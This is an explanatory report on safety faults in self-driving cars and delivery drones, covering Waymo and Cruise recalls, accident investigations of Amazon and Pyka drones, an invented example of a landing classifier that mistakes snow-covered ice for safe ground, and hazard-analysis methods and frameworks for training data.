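Waymo's trouble with motorway construction zones shows that a fault shared by a whole fleet can appear many times in one day. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

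Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception error, and missing training data are an obvious possible cause. Giving too much weight to other hazards would be an error in the car's priorities, which more images of construction zones would not correct. Waymo did not say how many events were of each kind, so it is unclear from the filing how far data were to blame.

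To remedy both problems, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also took operational steps, such as identifying planned closures better and having remote staff help more. Motorway service resumed on 25 June, and all vehicles capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June.

The problem continued after the update. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's motorways after three of its cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the state also cited a car that tried to drive around a police vehicle deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo stopped motorway service nationwide and filed a second recall, for which it was still developing a remedy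 on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

In a May 2026 recall, Waymo stated that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane that could be impassable and slow down without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). One had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. Because the software detects the water in such cases, a shortage of flood images in the training data is not the obvious explanation, although the car may still misjudge the depth. Waymo restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps as a temporary measure while it worked on a permanent one (NHTSA, 2026). These steps keep cars away from flooded roads but do not correct the fault.

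Waymo filed another recall in November 2026, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November. The brief public account does not explain what the software did when the officer was blocked from view.

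In several of these crashes, the car had detected something and then lost it. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions, Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian after another car hit her, and the rear section of the articulated bus hid its front. A data audit that counts images of pedestrians, buses and officers would miss this weakness, because each may be well represented. The audit would have to count sequences in which an object becomes hidden and then does something unexpected. Even a complete set of such sequences would not help software designed to discard past observations.

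Some collisions cannot yet be attributed to a particular fault. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) records that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car and that Waymo reported minor injuries. Two federal agencies, including NHTSA, have opened investigations. If the child appeared too close for any car to stop at that speed, a perfect detector would not have prevented the collision. Investigators would then have to ask whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school, with children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

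### How long the faults stayed hidden

Recall filings give the dates of the affected software, and these dates set an upper limit on how long a fault was in service before anyone noticed it.

| Fault | Earliest affected software | First event dated in the filing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | 12 January 2023 | 23 March 2023 | Update on 25 March 2023 |
| Cruise, pulling over after a collision | 26 October 2021 | 2 October 2023 | Driverless fleet paused on 26 October 2023 |
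| Waymo, school buses | 20 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | Update from 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Waymo, construction zones | 17 March 2022 | 11 April 2026 | Update from 16 to 29 June 2026 |

The four years in the last row overstate how long cars were exposed to the construction-zone fault. They are counted from the start date of the software as a whole, but a car could not drive into a motorway construction zone until the company began sending cars onto motorways, and the filing does not give the date of that decision. The school-bus fault was discovered after about a month, probably because stopped school buses are common and the police issue citations for passing them. The fault in Cruise's pullover software had almost no chance to appear, because few cars ever have a person trapped underneath.

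Both Cruise faults were discovered through a collision. As far as the filings show, Waymo found both of its faults without one, because its cars visibly broke traffic rules. A failure to detect a wheelchair user on the pavement might not be noticed this way, because it breaks no such rule.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo says its cars do better than comparable human drivers and cause far fewer crashes with injuries, according to The Straits Times article on the November recalls. The company's claim may well be true despite the cases above, because a crash rate is an average over all driving. Human drivers also hit pedestrians and enter closed lanes, and the driver who first hit the woman in San Francisco fled the scene.

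To make such a comparison, analysts divide the number of crashes by the distance driven and compare the result with a human rate. The outcome depends heavily on which human rate they choose. People do not report many minor crashes to the police, whereas driverless companies have to report theirs to NHTSA, so raw totals can make the automated cars look worse than they are. Comparing a fleet that avoids heavy snow and unfamiliar roads with drivers who face both can make the automated cars look better. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without emergency braking, so an attentive driver in a modern car is a harder standard to beat. That standard is arguably also fairer for a company that removes such equipment. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo equipment it had replaced.

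A large fleet can measure its injury rate with some precision, but deaths are too rare for that. Over 100 million miles, a distance Waymo has passed, a fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver would have about a one-in-three chance of recording no deaths. Waymo's claim about injuries can therefore rest on much stronger evidence than any claim about deaths.

Even an accurate average is poor evidence about a particular fault. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. The test car hit a bent post in one incident, and a parked car in another after the operator had taken control. The remaining two were vandalism by passers-by. None of these incidents would have led an analyst to suspect that the software could not predict the path of a woman pushing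 a bicycle.

Cruise's figures are just as hard to interpret. The company identified 1,113 reports that involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and NHTSA counted five collisions among them, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. That is one collision in about 220 conflicts, but the rate cannot be judged good or bad without a comparable count for human drivers. The total also does not show that the car might drive on with a person underneath.

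A company can also use a good average safety record to justify leaving a fault in service. After the dragging, Cruise kept its fleet on the road for more than three weeks. According to Koopman, its leaders justified this by the company's "overall driving and safety records" and dismissed the crash as an extremely rare "edge case". The argument has some force, since taking safe cars off the road could lead to more injuries if worse drivers replaced them. But the choice was seldom between running the whole fleet and running none of it. Cruise could have programmed its cars to stay stopped after any collision until a person had looked at the video, which would have removed the known danger with little effect on the average.

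Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, by which time the company had already updated its cars. The human rate can help a company judge how urgent a fault is and whether to suspend service while it works on a remedy, but it can't show that a fault is acceptable once engineers know how to remove it. None of the 12 citations involved a collision, so the school-bus fault added nothing to Waymo's crash rate.

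## Drones: a data shortfall followed from dataset to flight

The recall filings and accident reports on automated cars contain almost nothing about training data, so outsiders cannot trace a shortfall from a dataset to an accident. An invented example can show the complete path. A delivery drone is a suitable example because it rarely has to choose an emergency landing site, but the function must work the first time it is needed.

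### What a drone has to judge for itself

*Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, by Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), calls perception of the surroundings the key use of machine learning in drones. It also lists path planning, adaptive flight control and anomaly detection as uses. Three perception tasks matter most for the safety of other people.

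Amazon's MK30 delivery drone begins a "safe contingent landing" when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, or when several of its systems fail. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, it switches from forward to vertical flight and scans its surroundings for a clear spot to land. The article refers only to an "onboard perception system", which may combine learned and conventional methods.

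A drone also has to detect people and wires below it. The MK30 drops parcels from about 13 feet (4 metres), so it may have to descend past household cables and climb back up past them.

The third task is avoiding other aircraft. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that a company flying drones beyond its operators' sight in the United States has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how the drones will do this. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, and a drone needs no machine learning to receive the signal. A learned detector becomes important when an aircraft does not broadcast and the drone has to find it with a camera. Chain Store Age reports that Amazon flew aeroplanes and helicopters at its drones on different routes and at different angles, heights and speeds to test whether the drones would avoid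 them.

### How the view from the air differs

Developers of car software can draw on very large collections of labelled street scenes, but labelled images from low-flying drones are scarcer. The general photographs used to pretrain networks are mostly taken from about eye level, whereas a person seen from directly above appears as a head and shoulders.

Height adds another difficulty. The table gives the width in pixels of two things seen by a camera that points straight down and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

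| Height of drone | Adult's shoulders (0.5 m) | Cable (1 cm thick) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 125 | 2.5 |
| 30 m | 17 | 0.3 |
| 120 m | 4 | 0.1 |

Cameras on cars and drones both see people at many distances, but a car's camera stays nearly level at one height above the road, while a drone's camera rises, descends and tilts. If a team divides height into five ranges and tilt into four, it has 20 conditions to cover for each kind of ground.

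Alcorn and colleagues used rendered objects in random poses, and Dario and colleagues used runway images with added fog and blur. Their results suggest that changes in viewpoint and visibility affect how well vision models perform. But both sets of images were artificial, and finding a runway is a narrower task than judging unknown ground, so neither study gives an error rate for a delivery drone.

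A drone has to lift its own computer and the battery that powers it. The MK30 has a maximum weight of 82 pounds (37 kilograms) and carries parcels of up to 5 pounds. Developers can make the network faster by shrinking the images. Halving their width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels to process, but it reduces the adult seen from 30 metres to about 8 pixels.

Drones differ most from cars in what they can do after something goes wrong. A car can usually brake and stand still while its software or a person works out what to do. A drone on rotors can hover only as long as its battery and motors last, and one flying on its wings has to keep moving. A runtime monitor can reject a doubtful landing site, but each rejection uses up battery, and if it rejects every site, the drone will still come down when the battery runs out.

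### An invented example: ice under snow

The company, the classifier and the figures in this example are invented. The company delivers parcels by drone in a region with cold winters and many small lakes. If a motor fails or the battery runs low, a classifier sorts the ground in the camera image into "safe" and "unsafe" patches, and the drone heads for the nearest patch labelled safe. Snow-covered ice should count as unsafe because the drone, or a person who walks out to fetch it, may break through.

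The training set has 100,000 images. About 2,000 show snow-covered fields and only 20 show snow-covered ice. The team listed surfaces, including water, and weather conditions, including snow. It collected thousands of images for each entry, so both lists looked complete. Counting the images for each combination of surface and weather would have revealed the shortage. If the 20 images were spread evenly over five height ranges and four tilt ranges, there would be only one for each combination of height and tilt.

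Collecting more labelled winter images would not be simple, because an annotator may mistake a frozen pond under fresh snow for a field when seen from above. The labels would have to come from a map of lakes or a summer photograph of the same place. If the winter images contain too little information to distinguish ice from a field, even perfect labels will not help the classifier much.

The training data contains 2,020 flat white surfaces, 99 percent of which are safe, so the classifier learns that flat, white ground is safe. It still recognises about half of the new icy patches, perhaps those where reeds or a shoreline are visible.

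The team could have found this weakness before it had a test set by dividing the 20 images into five groups of four and training the classifier five times, leaving out a different group each time. Each version would then have classified the four images it had not trained on, and together they would have misclassified about ten of the 20. This would work only if no two groups shared a lake, so that each version was tested on lakes it had not trained on.

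Model verification uses 5,000 test images, of which ten show snow-covered ice. The classifier gets five of those ten wrong, along with 1 percent of the others, or about 50 images. Its overall accuracy is therefore 98.9 percent, which meets the company's requirement of 98.5 percent. It would still have passed if it had got all ten wrong.

If the engineers had counted the ten images separately, they would have had good reason to stop. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 percent would get five or more of the ten wrong in only about one test in 40 million. But ten images are too few to show that a repaired classifier is sound. By the rule of three, it would have to classify about 300 independent images of ice without a mistake before the engineers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent.

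The company then makes 2,000 test flights between May and August. It commands an emergency landing on 100 of them, and the drone lands safely on grass or gravel each time. The whole system, including the camera, classifier and flight controls, works in these tests, but none of them involves ice.

A few winter flights would have been enough to expose the fault. Testers could have commanded an emergency landing above a frozen lake, noted which patch the drone chose, and taken over well above the ground. If the classifier is wrong half the time, five such trials at different lakes have a 97 percent chance of at least one wrong choice. Replaying winter recordings through the drone's own computer would have been cheaper, but it would not have tested how the drone moves in response.

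In service, one flight in 10,000 needs an emergency landing, 2 percent of those landings occur over snow-covered ice, and the classifier gets half of these wrong:

1/10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1/1,000,000

The company can therefore expect one landing on ice per million flights. At 6,000 flights a day, it would reach a million in 167 days. Amazon's fleet is about that size, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*.

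However, the risk is confined to the months when the lakes are frozen. If ice lies for a quarter of the year, the rate in that quarter is four per million flights. If the company starts its service on 1 April, it completes its millionth flight in mid-September without encountering any ice, and its managers might take the clean record as evidence that emergency landings are safe. The 2 percent figure also has to hold for the landings that actually occur. Cold weakens batteries, so emergencies may be more common when the lakes are frozen, in which case a figure calculated from the map alone would be too low.

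Ordinary flights could have exposed the fault much sooner than emergencies. Suppose each drone had recorded, at one random moment per flight, which patch it would choose if it had to land. If emergencies also happen at random moments, 2 percent of the 6,000 daily records would come from drones over snow-covered ice, or 120 a day averaged over the year. The drone would have chosen the ice in about 60 of these. Comparing the records with a lake map would reveal the problem on the first cold days, whereas emergency landings on ice happen once every 167 days on average.

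*System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, by Devoid and Middendorf of the safety engineering company A-P-T Research, proposes a procedure that could have caught the gap early. It consists of four analyses, which cover the data, the model, the operating domain, and how the learned component fits into the rest of the system. In the example, the operating domain analysis would list frozen lakes, and the data analysis would find only 20 images of them. The paper does not measure how many hazards the procedure finds. It also justifies special treatment for learned components partly by claiming that they can give different outputs for the same input, but the ice classifier would need the same scrutiny if it gave the same wrong answer every time.

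Devoid and Middendorf reduce risk either by updating the dataset or by adding "guardrails", which are usually software controls on the component's output. In the ice example, a guardrail would reject any patch that a map shows as water, regardless of what the classifier has learned. It would miss a flooded meadow that froze last week, because the map is also data and can be wrong.

### What investigators have found

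The table lists accidents and incidents with delivery and cargo drones in the United States between December 2024 and November 2026.

| Date | Event | Cause established |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | Two MK30s lose power in flight, Oregon | Wrong altitude indication after a software update |
| 21 February 2025 | MK30 hits a cart in a landing test, Oregon | Failure to keep clear of an obstacle |
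| 1 October 2025 | Two MK30s hit a crane, Arizona | None in the factual report |
| 18 November 2025 | MK30 clips an internet cable, Texas | None; the NTSB did not investigate |
| 4 February 2026 | MK30 hits an apartment building, Texas | None in early reports |
| 17 March 2026 | Pyka cargo drone hits a tree, West Virginia | Wrong obstacle height in mission planning |
| 20 November 2026 | MK30 hits a cable, Michigan | None yet |

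Neither a learned component nor its training data is among the established causes. This is weak evidence that the training data were good, because the published findings mostly cover what the drones hit, with little about what their software detected.

The February 2025 accident comes closest to the invented example. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon was testing the MK30's contingent landing. Employees put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended and struck the cart. It came to a stop on the ground, then climbed again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed, although nothing had broken beforehand.

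The NTSB did not travel to the scene or explain in its report why the MK30 failed to avoid the cart. The software may not have detected the cart, or may have detected it but prioritized getting away from the drone above. Only a failure to detect the cart would suggest a gap in the training data. Either way, the test exposed a weakness in a function that customers' flights would seldom use, much as commanded landings over a frozen lake would have done in the example.

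### Obstacles missing from the plan

Two of the accidents involved faulty obstacle data, which people collect before a flight. No model learned from these data, but they had faults that are also familiar in training sets.

Before a test flight of the Pyka Pelican, an autonomous fixed-wing cargo aircraft, the operator's staff measured the tops of nearby trees at about 46 feet (14 metres) above the runway. The trees stood on ground lower than the runway, but the planning software assumed that each height was measured from the foot of the tree, so it placed the treetops too low. The staff also missed one tree that was about 15 feet taller than its neighbours. NTSB Reports' *March 17, 2026 · Pyka Pelican Cargo · N136ZP* (2026), an independent website's copy of the investigators' findings, gives the wrong height as the probable cause.

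The first mistake made the data inconsistent, because the people and the software measured from different levels, and the missing tree made it incomplete. The aircraft made several passes to check its clearance, and an observer stood level with the tallest obstacle on the approach, but neither precaution revealed the problem. The aircraft had no lidar or similar sensor that could have detected the tree and stopped the landing.

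In Arizona, the obstacle data were out of date. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. On 1 October 2025 they finished the morning scan at about 6:58 and found nothing in the way. Workers erected a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and an MK30 drone flew into it at 9:49, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025). The crane reached to about 197 feet, and the planned route was at about 200 feet.

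A second MK30 hit the same crane at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). The first drone had reached the crane less than two minutes after leaving the delivery centre. If the second flew a similar route at a similar speed, it left about seven minutes after the first crashed. Both drones lacked the same information, and nobody had yet used the first crash to correct the second drone's route.

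Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying the company was confident that there "wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". Amazon has introduced visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. Its statement may be true if it means that nothing malfunctioned, but under ISO 21448 a drone that works as designed and flies into a crane still has a functional insufficiency. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted in FLYING, saw two crashes into the same obstacle as a sign of a "systemic problem". The factual report does not discuss whether the drones' own sensors should have detected the crane.

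### Cables and a false landing

MK30 drones have twice hit a cable while climbing away from a customer's garden. One, in Waco, Texas, damaged its propellers and made a contingency landing. The other, in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller, got tangled in power lines and came down on a neighbour's garage. The customer there told reporters he had seen the drone below the wire before it rose and hit the wire, according to Mint.

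In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, the head of Airspace Link, which coordinates drone traffic, including Amazon's, said that some locations are not mapped well enough. He said the remedy is probably more detection on the aircraft itself. Detection is hard because a thin cable seen from 30 metres up covers only a fraction of a pixel, as the widths above show, and a downward-facing camera cannot see the cable at all once the drone has descended past it. Training the detector on more images of cables would not help in either position, but a sharper camera, an upward-facing sensor or a memory of what the drone passed on the way down might.

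WXYZ also reports that operators must tell the FAA about incidents that cause a serious injury or more than 500 dollars of damage to property other than the drone. In the invented example, an operator whose drone sank through the ice without hurting anyone would not have to report it. The regulator might never learn of the first few cases, even though reports of them could help prevent an injury.

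The crashes of December 2024 had a different origin. Two MK30s were preparing to land at Amazon's test range when they cut power to their propellers, one at 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports light rain at the time. According to DroneDJ (2025), a software change had made the drones' lidar more sensitive, and in the rain it falsely indicated that they were on the ground. But FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* is an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, with no mention of weather.

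The sources agree on the update but disagree on the trigger. If rain was the trigger, the update introduced a fault that stayed latent until the first wet flight. Either way, the software wrongly registered both aircraft as landed and switched off their motors, which is safe on the ground but destroyed them in the air. The backup landing sensors that Amazon had removed might have contradicted the false reading.

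Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025, but it told Chain Store Age that the December incident was not the main reason. FLYING reports that the company had begun flying in the Arizona desert and had found that dust could interfere with the drones' altitude sensors. The desert changed the operational design domain, so a weakness that mattered little elsewhere became a fault in the same sensors there.

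### Limiting harm with SORA

Many European drone operators have to assess the risk of a flight before an authority permits it. One accepted method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. SORA starts from the planned operation (what kind of drone will fly, where, when and how high) and rates two dangers.

The first rating, the ground risk class, depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. In version 2.5 of the method, a tenfold increase in population density generally raises the class by one. An operator can lower it by fitting a parachute, for example, or by flying when fewer people are outside. The second rating, the air risk class, reflects how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. An operator can lower it by choosing airspace or hours with less traffic. The two ratings together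 give a level from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger evidence of having met a list of safety objectives. The operator must also show that the drone will not stray into neighbouring areas where the risk is higher.

The benefit of restricting the location is easy to estimate:

people hit per hour = crashes per hour × area struck × people per unit of area

Suppose a drone crashes once every 10,000 flight hours and strikes an area of 50 square metres. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, it would hit an average of 0.25 people per crash, or one person every 40,000 hours. Over countryside with five people per square kilometre, it would hit one person every 40 million hours. This thousandfold reduction does not depend on why the drone crashes, so it also applies to faults nobody has discovered.

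This is why researchers at the DLR see SORA as a way to allow learned components before anyone can state their failure rates. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations of Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering for Unmanned Aircraft*, suggest that it could enable techniques that are hard to certify. Schopferer and colleagues compare SORA's operational limits with the operational design domain of a learned component. Established risk analysis in aviation relies on statistical failure rates, and they call how to obtain these for machine learning "an open question". They propose letting a component work only under narrow conditions, such as daylight or certain phases of flight, while a runtime monitor checks that the drone stays within them. They have flown such monitors on a helicopter drone, but the wider argument is still a proposal, with no measurements of how much risk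 it would remove.

A monitor can easily check position, height and time, but to check for snow-covered ice it would have to solve the classifier's own problem. The company in the example would need a substitute that the monitor can check, such as a ban on flights within 500 metres of a mapped lake between November and April. That rule would keep the fault from activating, but the company would think of writing it only if it already suspected ice. SORA does not examine what a component learned from its data. Separate guidance covers that, such as the W-shaped development process of EASA, the European aviation regulator.

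Limits based on population can even make a given fault cause failures more often. To lower its ground risk class, the company might move its routes from towns to open country, where there are more lakes. If the share of emergency landings over snow-covered ice rose from 2 to 10 percent, landings on the ice would rise from one to five per million flights. Fewer people would be under the drone when it came down, but anyone who walked out to retrieve it would still be in danger.

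A parachute can help a drone land safely after an accident, but it doesn't protect people from parts that have broken off. In June 2023, a delivery drone hit a building in Balbriggan, near Dublin, while descending to a customer's address. Its parachute opened, it landed in a clear area, and investigators received no reports of injuries, according to the *Final Report* (2026) of Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU). In July 2022, in the same town, a bolt on a drone broke from metal fatigue and a propeller blade came off. The parachute opened and the drone reached the ground with minor damage, but AAIU's *Final Report* (2024) records that the loose blade struck a person and caused a minor injury.

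## Methods for finding and removing data faults before harm

Operating limits and parachutes reduce the harm a fault can do, but the fault stays in the model. To remove it, engineers have to find the gap or mistake in the data, preferably before paying for a large image dataset. Most methods for this adapt older safety engineering techniques. Self-driving car companies also use their fleets to find failures, then retrain the model on what the cars recorded.

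### From a hazard to a data requirement

A hazard analysis of a dataset begins with something dangerous that the whole system could do. Engineers ask which missing or wrong attribute of the data could cause it, rate the effect, and derive a requirement for the data. Carter, Chan and colleagues propose a version called data hazard analysis in the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023). They propose doing the analysis before choosing data sources, so that it guides what the team collects.

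The table works through one invented row of such an analysis for a pedestrian detector.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| System hazard | The car does not brake for a person in its path |
| Part of the data | Images of people at night |
| Shortfall | No wheelchair users |
| Effect on the model | The detector treats a wheelchair user in the dark as background |
| Effect on the car | The planner receives an empty road and keeps its speed |
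| Severity and likelihood | Catastrophic, low |
| Assurance level | DSAL3 |
| Requirement for training data | Wheelchair users at night, on lit and unlit roads, at all distances up to 50 metres |
| Requirement for verification data | 300 separate encounters of the same kind, on other streets |

The assurance level comes from the 2025 guidance of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which has five data safety assurance levels, from DSAL0 to DSAL4. In its usual matrix, a catastrophic risk gets DSAL4 if its likelihood is high or medium and DSAL3 if it is low. Because failure rates for data often do not exist, the level sets how rigorous the safety argument has to be, not how likely a failure is. The team still has to judge a likelihood to find the level, and rare conditions are easy to underrate. A risk of "significant" severity drops from DSAL3 to DSAL1 if the team changes its likelihood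 from high to low.

The figure of 300 follows from the rule of three, if the safety requirement allows the detector to miss at most 1 percent of these encounters. No such formula gives the amount of training data needed, so the team has to start with a provisional number, such as 50 wheelchair users, and add more as long as the miss rate on other wheelchair users keeps falling.

It may be unable to find that many. Carter and colleagues suggest filling the gap with synthetic data or placing a requirement on another part of the system, which here might be a lower speed on unlit roads. They also suggest reporting any remaining gap to the certification authority. This is a sensible rule because someone then has to accept a gap that might otherwise go unnoticed.

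The road-sign example by Paterson and colleagues uses the same method with more steps. The hazard is a car that drives past a stop sign. They start from the number of signs a careful human driver might miss per 1,000 miles, then allow for how many signs the car will encounter and how many camera frames show each one. The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must stay below 1 percent per frame, and the reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one. They then translate these three requirements into a single score for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold across the listed levels of rain, fog and glare.

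Each translation can lose information. If engineers pool the frames of all signs, a detector that misses a few frames of every sign can score the same 95 percent as one that misses one sign in 20 entirely. Paterson and colleagues recognise this danger in general terms, and ask for a justification that the model's score implies that the three original requirements are met.

A data requirement can be precise and still do little for safety if it is not based on a hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues give three example requirements for a driving dataset: at least 2,200 frames in the test set, at least 10,000 fully annotated images in the training and validation sets, and pedestrians who are up to 70 percent hidden. A team could meet all three with images filmed only at midday. At ten frames a second, 2,200 frames can come from less than four minutes of driving. Abbaspour and colleagues want reviewers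 to trace each figure to a safety requirement and check that it is large enough, but they do not derive the figures.

### Guide words and latent hazards

The hard part of the analysis is thinking of what the shortfall might be. Chemical engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s and developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of experts divides a plant into parts and applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "less" and "more", to what each part should do. For example, combining "no" with "flow" leads the team to ask what happens if a pipe runs dry.

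Zendel and colleagues adapted the HAZOP technique to computer vision in a checklist called CV-HAZOP. Each entry names a place where something can go wrong, a guide word, the consequence and the risk. Carter and colleagues counted 1,469 entries. A team can check whether its dataset contains an example of each one, without having to write the list itself.

If five experts each spend 15 minutes on every one of the 1,469 entries, the list takes about 1,800 person-hours. Many dangerous inputs are also combinations, such as wheelchair users at night, and the entries form more than a million pairs, so nobody can check every combination by hand. The team can use the system hazard to choose which pairs to check.

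*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the inside of the network. The example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the system level, pairing "no" with "action" points to an erratic path, for instance because the camera has stopped sending data. At the development level, pairing "wrong" with "label" points to low prediction accuracy caused by a person's labelling mistake.

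They call a problem at either of the two lower levels a latent hazard because it cannot hurt anyone until it reaches the hardware. "Latent" therefore means indirect here, unlike in "latent fault", and applies whether or not anyone knows about the problem.

Their new guide words include "Incapable", for data that nobody can label, and "Perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered. An aerial image of a snowy pond that looks just like a field is an example of the first. Low prediction accuracy, the latent hazard they most often link to bad labels, is too coarse. A model can miss every wheelchair user at night and still have high accuracy, so the entry would have to name the subset of data on which the model fails.

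Qi and colleagues connect the levels by looking for shared guide words. For example, "no localisation" in the software may explain "no action" by the vehicle. They acknowledge that this works only if the experts choose matching words. They also sketch a probability network linking causes to mitigations, but its numbers are only illustrative, and they leave its practical use as an open problem.

### Failure modes, fault trees and control actions

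In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and trace the effect on the next level up. In Carter and colleagues' version for machine learning, the parts are the attributes, sources and samples of the dataset, and the next level is the trained model. A related form examines the process that produces the data, including, for example, what happens if annotators skip small figures in dark images. FMEA typically considers one failure at a time, so it has the same difficulty with combinations as a list of guide words.

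Abbaspour and colleagues compare HAZOP and FMEA with fault trees, which work down from a hazard to its causes, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from commands that would be unsafe in some situation. The table applies all four techniques to the wheelchair user example and lists the weaknesses Abbaspour and colleagues identify.

| Method | Where the analysis might start | Main weaknesses |
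|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | "No" applied to wheelchair users at night | Laborious, depends on expert judgement |
| FMEA | Annotators skip small figures in the dark | Long lists, may miss interactions |
| Fault tree | The car does not brake for a person | Needs a hazard that engineers already know |
| STPA | The planner keeps its speed while someone crosses | Needs expertise, yields too many scenarios to rank easily |

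Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods together. The methods complement one another to some extent, since STPA can expose a dangerous interaction between modules that a list of data failures would leave out. But the same experts usually supply the ideas for every method, so a team that has never thought of frozen lakes may well leave them out of all four analyses. The team should also take ideas from accident reports, other companies' recalls and people who use the roads differently.

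### What four frameworks demand as evidence

Hazard analysis produces requirements. Four frameworks describe how a team can then show that its data and model meet them.

AMLAS, the University of York's method, requires a written argument that supports each claim with a named document. The documents for the data include a report justifying the requirements, a log of how the team generated the data, and the validation results. Paterson and colleagues want the independent team that collects the verification data to work with an "adversarial mindset" and to include difficult cases, such as an obscured sign in fog at dusk, more often than they occur on the road.

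ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for the dataset, with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks whether the data meet their requirements, and validation checks whether they suit the intended use. A dataset can pass verification but fail validation if its requirements omit night-time conditions. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the standard recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation.

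The W-shaped process comes from a joint project of the regulator EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. A learned component adds a second V for data and training. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) requires evidence at two points that a simpler process could skip. Engineers must check that the model still performs on the aircraft's computer as it did in the laboratory, because the conversion can change its outputs. An independent verification of data and learning then checks that the data were complete and representative, and that the team used them correctly throughout.

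A team following the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance lists its data, links each risk to a property that the data could lose, and assigns and justifies an assurance level. It must then produce evidence with the rigour that this level requires. The guidance also requires the team to assess missing and hidden data, and to make a new assessment whenever the data, the system or its use changes.

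| Framework | Characteristic evidence about data | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Safety argument, justified data requirements, independent verification data | Voluntary method, published as guidance in 2021 and in a journal in 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Traceable requirements, safety analyses, verification and validation of the dataset | Publicly available specification of 2024, a preliminary form of ISO document |
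| W-shaped process | Independent verification of data and learning, checks on the flight computer | Non-binding report, last revised in January 2024 |
| Data Safety Guidance | Assurance levels, data risks linked to properties, report on missing data | Voluntary guidance, version 4.0 of February 2026 |

None of these documents is binding by itself, but a contract or a regulator can make any of them binding. Cima and colleagues' report states that it creates no expectations about future certification. EASA's roadmap left formal rules to a later phase, after a first set of guidelines. Wherever existing standards have their own objectives for data, they take precedence over the club's guidance. The companion volume, SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 2)* (2026), explains how to carry out the work, and the club plans further material on machine learning.

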